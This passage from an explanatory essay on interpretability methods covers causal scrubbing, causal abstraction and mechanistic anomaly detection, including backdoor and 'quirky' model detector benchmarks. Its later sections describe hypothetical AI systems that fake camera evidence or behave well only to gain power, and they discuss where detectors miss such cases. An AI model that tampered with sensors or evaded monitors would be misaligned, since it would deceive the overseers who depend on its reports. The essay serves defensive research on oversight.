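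The same question arises for a node that is constant on all the inputs of interest but would change on others. Swaps can combine values that never occur together, which can put later nodes in states that no real input produces. The local test never passes such states on to further nodes, so it accepts some explanations that describe the node as a constant and that the other tests sometimes reject.

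An explanation that merely keeps the whole input is useless, but it passes causal scrubbing. Two different inputs never give the same value at any node of H, so the test allows no replacements and the output cannot change.

A double pendulum is chaotic, so tiny rounding differences grow until two simulations of it no longer resemble each other. The local test adds up the rounding errors of the individual steps, and the total is small. The other two tests let the errors compound, so after a long enough run the 32-bit version counts as completely wrong. Both results are reasonable, because the two programs use the same algorithm, but by then one can't be used to predict where the other's pendulum will be.

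Jenner doubted that it would be better to accept only explanations that pass all of the tests, or to demand full causal abstraction on the tree. A stricter test makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and may force them to include more of the network. He thought there was very poor evidence for the hope that explanations which pass strict tests will also hold on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who plans to edit a network's internal values has a good reason to test the distant effects of interventions, and a much stronger one than someone who only wants to predict the network's behaviour. He also suspected that the particular combinations of features in these methods were largely historical accidents, and that the methods would often agree in practice.

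### A common theory, and what it leaves open

Jenner had suggested that causal abstraction could unify the three approaches. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to many interpretability methods, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. It also treats abstract interpretation, the program-analysis technique that a reader had recommended to Jenner, as a special case.

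Causal scrubbing fits the theory less naturally, because it never intervenes on H. The theory represents it with a different high-level model, which has only an input, an output and a switch that indicates whether scrubbing took place. The test then measures whether scrubbing preserves the behaviour, and H is used only to choose the swaps.

The theory also allows for networks that spread information over several neurons. In one example, two neurons store two binary inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron holds a mix of both inputs, and rotating the coordinates back separates them. Researchers can translate a layer into new coordinates, swap values there, and translate back. In practice they usually train a rotation to make the swaps succeed, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows other translations, including nonlinear ones.

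Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the definition becomes almost empty. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible translation of each layer makes the algorithm match the network on every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
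- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some setting of the neurons produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and ordered in a suitable way, for the algorithm to fit into it.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if the translation is complicated enough, it can identify the input from the layer's values and, after a swap, pick a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

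They also tested whether such translations can be learned. In the first task, a three-layer network had to classify two pairs of objects as alike if the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear translations, accuracy for algorithms that first compute whether the objects in a pair are equal fell sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores this information. With non-linear translations, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for an untrained network with random weights, it was over 80%.

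The second task was the name-completion problem that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the correct name. Non-linear translations matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear translation matched it almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The match under linear translations followed the model's performance much more closely.

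The random models provide the strongest evidence. They cannot contain a learned algorithm for handling names, so the translation must be supplying it. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An algorithm that simply copies the first object also stayed near 50% accuracy on the equality task with every kind of translation, even though the theorem says that a perfect translation exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the translations they trained.

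### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers raised the same problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that if computing only requires a mapping from physical states to computational states, almost every physical object performs every computation. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we label the first with the first state of any automaton, the second with the next, and so on, the rock counts as running that automaton.

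David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computational state has several components. Each must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the parts must affect one another in the right way, even in circumstances that never arise. A rock's labels do not meet this standard. Causal abstraction also requires separate parts and correct responses to interventions, but the 2025 theorem shows that networks can meet those requirements trivially. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that the theorem is in effect a stronger triviality argument.

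They accept the result. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some translation of the system, and they are willing to allow any translation. Someone who knew the translation could, at least in principle, use it to control the network, with the effects the algorithm predicts. But they think a true claim of this kind is a good explanation only if it also predicts what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work when the faces are replaced with arrows.

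This division is sensible, and the failure on new names supports it. Geiger and colleagues are also reassured by how hard the required translations are to find. They are hard to find for the copying algorithm, but less so for the others, for which Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect translations.

Simple translations can be a problem too. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but never computes whether the second pair matches. The second pair matches exactly when the two computed values are equal, so a one-line translation recovers the missing result. Many people would still hesitate to say that the circuit computes it.

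### What this means for the local test

None of these works applies the theorem to locally consistent abstractions, but the definition of those abstractions leads to a similar problem. Suppose H gives the right outputs and the value of each relevant node of L identifies the input. Then A can recover the input from that value and return whatever H assigns to the node. As long as all the parents' values come from one input, the consistency condition holds at every node, whatever else H contains. Without limits on A, the local test can therefore accept the invented circuits it is meant to reject.

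Causal scrubbing and the original form of interchange intervention accuracy avoid this problem because they don't use a trained map. But the problem can return if researchers are allowed to rewrite the network's graph without restriction before they run the test.

The adding network shows that limiting A to linear maps is not enough. Suppose one location stores all three numbers, a second stores z, and the output node adds up the three numbers at the first location and ignores the second. Under H, the first location holds x + y and the network then adds z. A only has to add two of the stored numbers, which is a linear operation and works for unseen numbers. H passes the local test on every ordinary input, although the network never computes x + y. If the first location takes its value from the input (4, 5, 6) and the second from (1, 2, 3), H predicts 12 but the network outputs 15. Drawing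 each parent's value from a separate input therefore lets the local test catch this mistake, but it does not help with a node that has only one parent.

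## Detecting unusual reasons, and Jenner's later verdict

The tests in the previous section check whether an explanation fits a network. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with an explanation that fits on ordinary inputs and looks for new inputs where that explanation no longer fits. Jenner tried to use abstractions of computations for this purpose.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, introduced the problem in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, where an AI model predicts what several cameras will show over the next hour. Normally the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view because light will keep reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the predicted images are the same, but only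 because the robber has built something that reflects light in the same way. A good detector would flag this case even though the images look normal.

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, give a detection task three components:

- a function, usually a neural network
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour counts as normal by assumption
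- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous.

Whoever trains the detector has the network and a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but they don't know which are anomalous. If they did, detection would be an ordinary classification problem.

ARC considers a number f(x) computed from the model's output, such as the model's confidence that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, ARC's goal is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among trusted inputs.

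Looking for unusual reasons is different from looking for strange inputs, because a model can process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. It is also different from looking for bad outputs, which people may not recognise if they are complex enough. Jenner (2024) explains in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* that the hope is that all the bad outputs have unusual reasons. The detector will also flag some harmless outputs, but that is often acceptable if there aren't too many.

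### What counts as a reason

Someone who fully understood a network could tell when it started producing outputs for a new reason. A detector might do the same without anyone understanding the old reason or the new one, because it only has to recognise that they differ. But it needs a rule for which internal differences matter, because a network's internal values differ at least slightly between almost any two inputs, and a detector that reacted to every difference would be useless. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels acknowledged that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem.

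ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof and open to revision. A 2026 overview from ARC gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. A reasonable first guess is 50%. Suppose we then check 100 of the numbers and find that 60 have an even number. In a heuristic argument, we presume that the unchecked numbers are unrelated to the checked ones, so our estimate stays almost exactly at 50%, whereas a pollster would now estimate 60%. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be a further argument that explains the connection and corrects the estimate.

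An argument of this kind, applied to a neural network, would start from the weights and explain why the network does well on trusted inputs. ARC's Eric Neyman describes how a detector could use this explanation in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. The explanation would refer to certain features of the network's internal values, such as the product of three values, and the detector would look for inputs on which those features are unusual.

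ARC thought causal scrubbing might also provide a suitable definition of an explanation, but expected it to meet similar difficulties. In 2024 Jenner and his co-authors considered abstractions a reasonable candidate too. They thought abstractions were probably less general than heuristic arguments, but there were already practical ways to use them on large networks. The prime-factor example suggests one way they are less general, since its argument explains an average without describing any simpler computation that mirrors the original.

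### A detector built from an abstraction

A detector based on the consistency condition could fit an abstraction on trusted inputs, measure how badly each new input violates the condition, and flag inputs with large violations.

For example, suppose a network L has a node d that equals 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and a node s that equals 1 if someone has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The output is 1, meaning the diamond appears on camera, if d or s is 1. Nobody tampers with the camera in the trusted inputs, so s is always 0 there. An explanation H that leaves out s and copies d to the output therefore fits the trusted inputs perfectly.

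| Input | d | s | Output of L | Output of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted, diamond absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, a picture hides a theft | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New, a picture but no theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detector flags the theft because L and H disagree. It misses the last case, although s has a value that never occurred on trusted inputs. We could fix this by adding s to H and describing it as always 0, so that the check fails at s. But then the detector would also flag harmless changes. For example, if the network has a node for whether the lights are on, and they were on in every trusted input, the detector would flag a broken bulb.

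The 2024 project list suggests searching instead for any explanation that works on the trusted inputs but fails on the new one. In the last case, "d and not s" is such an explanation, because it matches both trusted rows but wrongly predicts 0 for the new input. However, an unrestricted search can find one for every input outside the trusted sample, so someone has to decide which explanations to consider.

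The choice of the map A also matters. The black-box abstraction, which runs the rest of the computation inside A, is consistent on every input, so a detector using it would never flag anything. A very flexible trained map can instead lead a detector to flag too much. The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained often failed on names they had not seen, so a detector built on them might flag a sentence just because it contains a new name.

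Jenner wrote *cupbearer*, a code library for detection experiments. The software index ecosyste.ms dates it to March 2023, about seven weeks after the agenda. Its documentation describes a common interface for trying any detector on any task, and a few baseline detectors for comparison. It doesn't describe a detector based on abstractions, and it reports no results. Jenner does not seem to have published results for such a detector elsewhere, so the procedure above illustrates the idea and is not a tested method.

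### From definitions to benchmarks

By April 2024 Jenner was working mainly on experiments. The project list proposed building harder and harder benchmarks, and better detectors to solve them, rather than looking for a principled definition of "reasons". Abstractions were one of its twelve research directions.

Several others involved backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger and can therefore score a detector exactly. Scoring detectors also offered a way to measure progress in interpretability without judging whether anyone understands the network better. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels thought many easy improvements remained, partly because very few people were working on the problem. They also saw a serious risk that every benchmark with known answers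 would be a poor stand-in for realistic cases.

### Looking ahead in chess

One of the agenda's examples was an imaginary chess network that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in a real network, the one in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess engine. The full engine combines the network with a search procedure that programmers wrote. They removed the search to find out whether the network had learned to consider future moves by itself. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square.

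They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and discarded those that Leela got wrong. They also discarded those that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. This left 22,500. For each remaining puzzle, they found a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network.

The main experiment was an interchange intervention. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original board but replaced its internal values for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. The square where Leela's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its values in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's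 destination, which matter for obvious reasons, the most important of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could also predict Leela's next move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

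The interventions are stronger evidence than the classifier because they show that Leela uses the information it contains. But the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply does not land on the same square as the first move, and the selection reduced the share of such puzzles. The reply lands on that square, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. They did not offer a complete explanation H of how it chooses moves, so they did not need to decide which test such an explanation should pass.

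Later work suggests that a complete explanation would be complicated. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and attributes the failures to learned priors that override look-ahead. An explanation that included only look-ahead would predict the wrong move on these puzzles.

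### What Jenner regretted

In January 2025 Jenner published a list of his research mistakes from the previous two years. The first was staying too attached to the idea of using abstractions for anomaly detection. He still thought the idea could have merit, but said he had "wasted a lot of time on it". He wrote that he should have paid more attention to simple baselines, including versions of his own method with parts removed, and worried more when he couldn't beat them. Several researchers he respected had told him to consider simpler methods. He later explained that their warnings had little effect because most of the ideas that had excited him as much in the past had more or less worked.

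Jenner also thought he had spent too long on cupbearer. Because of the library, he leaned towards experiments that were easy to run with it and was reluctant to try others. He had tried to build a research field before he had interesting results, and had several times looked into related work too late. He also regretted not working on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to act against their developers. He had assumed many other people would switch to it.

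Jenner had done purely conceptual work without collaborators or good mentorship, and with only about two and a half years of research experience. He had expected to be unusually good at it and still found that plausible, but he did not think it had been a good use of time. He thought such work fails unless the researcher has strong collaborators, good feedback from experiments, or a lot of experience.

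This is a judgement about how Jenner spent his time, not about the mathematics. His failure to beat simple baselines counts against abstractions as a detection method, but without published figures, nobody else can tell whether the idea or the implementation was at fault.

About a year and a half into his doctorate, Jenner had already written that he had become less excited about conceptual research, especially his own, because he now thought it was less often useful and harder to do well. He made an exception for ARC's work. He had also been wrong to think that experimental research didn't suit him. Experiments had motivated him less in his theoretical projects because they were an afterthought there.

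A commenter said one could predict almost all of these changes by assuming that Jenner wanted to fit in with a pleasant social group working on AI risk. Jenner agreed that he had moved towards the views of people around him, and that social influence had probably played some part. But he thought he also had good reasons, including specific arguments, new data and his own experience of what worked. He added that he had copied some of his earlier views from his previous group. Both explanations could be true, and we can't judge from either whether the theory was worth pursuing.

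Jenner's best argument for returning to the agenda came from a worry about his experimental work. Future AI systems might be able to do much of that work, and people might not need it to use those systems safely. If so, it would make sense to postpone that work and spend the time now on problems that are hard to hand over to AI. Defining a good explanation might be one of them. Once researchers have a definition they trust, they can safely let AI search for explanations that satisfy it.

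Jenner saw two weaknesses in this argument. Conceptual research is hard to do without some experiments, and he did not trust his forecasts of which work AI would take over first. The interpretability agent that Haklay and colleagues tested in 2026 gives the argument some support, since its explanations were competitive but hard to grade. But AI tools now also help with theory, including ARC's. Jenner has since worked on monitoring AI models.

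### How detection has fared

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested many detectors on "quirky" language models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, and follow an unreliable rule when it contains the name Bob. Each detector learned from easy Alice questions and had to recognise the Bob behaviour on hard questions. To stop detectors from relying on the name, EleutherAI later used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names they had not seen.

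The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the best detector that judged each input separately averaged 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B. It measured only how far the network's internal values were from their average on trusted inputs, allowing for how they normally vary together. A detector that could also examine the unlabelled test inputs as a group reached 0.94. EleutherAI credits Jenner with suggesting this second method. Both methods are purely statistical and involve no abstraction.

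The results were much worse on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, give the best score on each dataset, three of which show the pattern:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |

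Llama's quirks were weaker, which explains some of the difference. On three other datasets, it had not properly learned to distinguish the two kinds of name, so the detectors had little to detect. But it had learned the distinction for city populations, and the detectors still did little better than chance.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a more mechanistic approach, which estimates how intervening on each attention head would change the output. Its best average was 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for the best method that used internal values directly. On Llama it was 0.730 against 0.762. Combining the two approaches did not help. Like Jenner, they found that a more principled method did not reliably beat a simple one. They concluded that such detectors might be useful when the stakes are low. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging and said the group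 would give the work lower priority.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that has done better on backdoors. It makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how the network's error changes on each input. If the network uses the same mechanism on two inputs, its errors on them should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new input if the errors on it do not move with those on trusted inputs. This is in effect another definition of a shared reason, and it requires neither a simpler model H nor a map A.

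On image models with seven kinds of backdoor, the method scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a defence blocks the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean images, so doing nothing scores 0.5. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the method's score fell to 0.63 and the earlier defence's to 0.59. These scores use the best threshold for each detector, which someone using the detector in practice would have to choose without knowing the answers.

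On language models, Keenan and colleagues' method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. In one test, the trigger was the user's profession, which the model had to infer from a short biography, and the distance measure that had done well for EleutherAI scored only 0.55. They report that their method also separates the two behaviours of quirky models. However, it needs much more computation than the older detectors, and most of the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted. It also needs trusted inputs on which the network is known both to give the right answer and to work in the normal way.

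### The Alignment Research Center since 2022

The 2026 overview, which gives one researcher's view, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as mostly "on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher cannot say how it would work.

ARC is focusing on why models perform well. It wants methods that estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as efficiently as running the network on random examples. It has such a method for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to account for that structure in even one non-trivial case.

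A former ARC researcher, now at the European AI Office, criticises the original plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted inputs, and the AI defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. ARC's staff agreed that such cases would probably cause false alarms, but disagreed about how strange a harmless event would have to be to cause one. The former researcher suspected that a new type of drill might be enough. The plan could also miss a real threat, because an AI that behaves well only to gain power may be acting for that same reason when it turns on people.

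ARC's proposed remedy uses the fact that half-finished tampering tends to leave inconsistent evidence. If the AI fakes the picture on two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Honest protection shouldn't have this effect. But if the robber is tampering and the AI is defending the cameras, removing half of the defence also produces inconsistent pictures, and the detector would flag the AI for tampering. The former researcher was more troubled that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like.

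Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. He still believes explanations could help distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.
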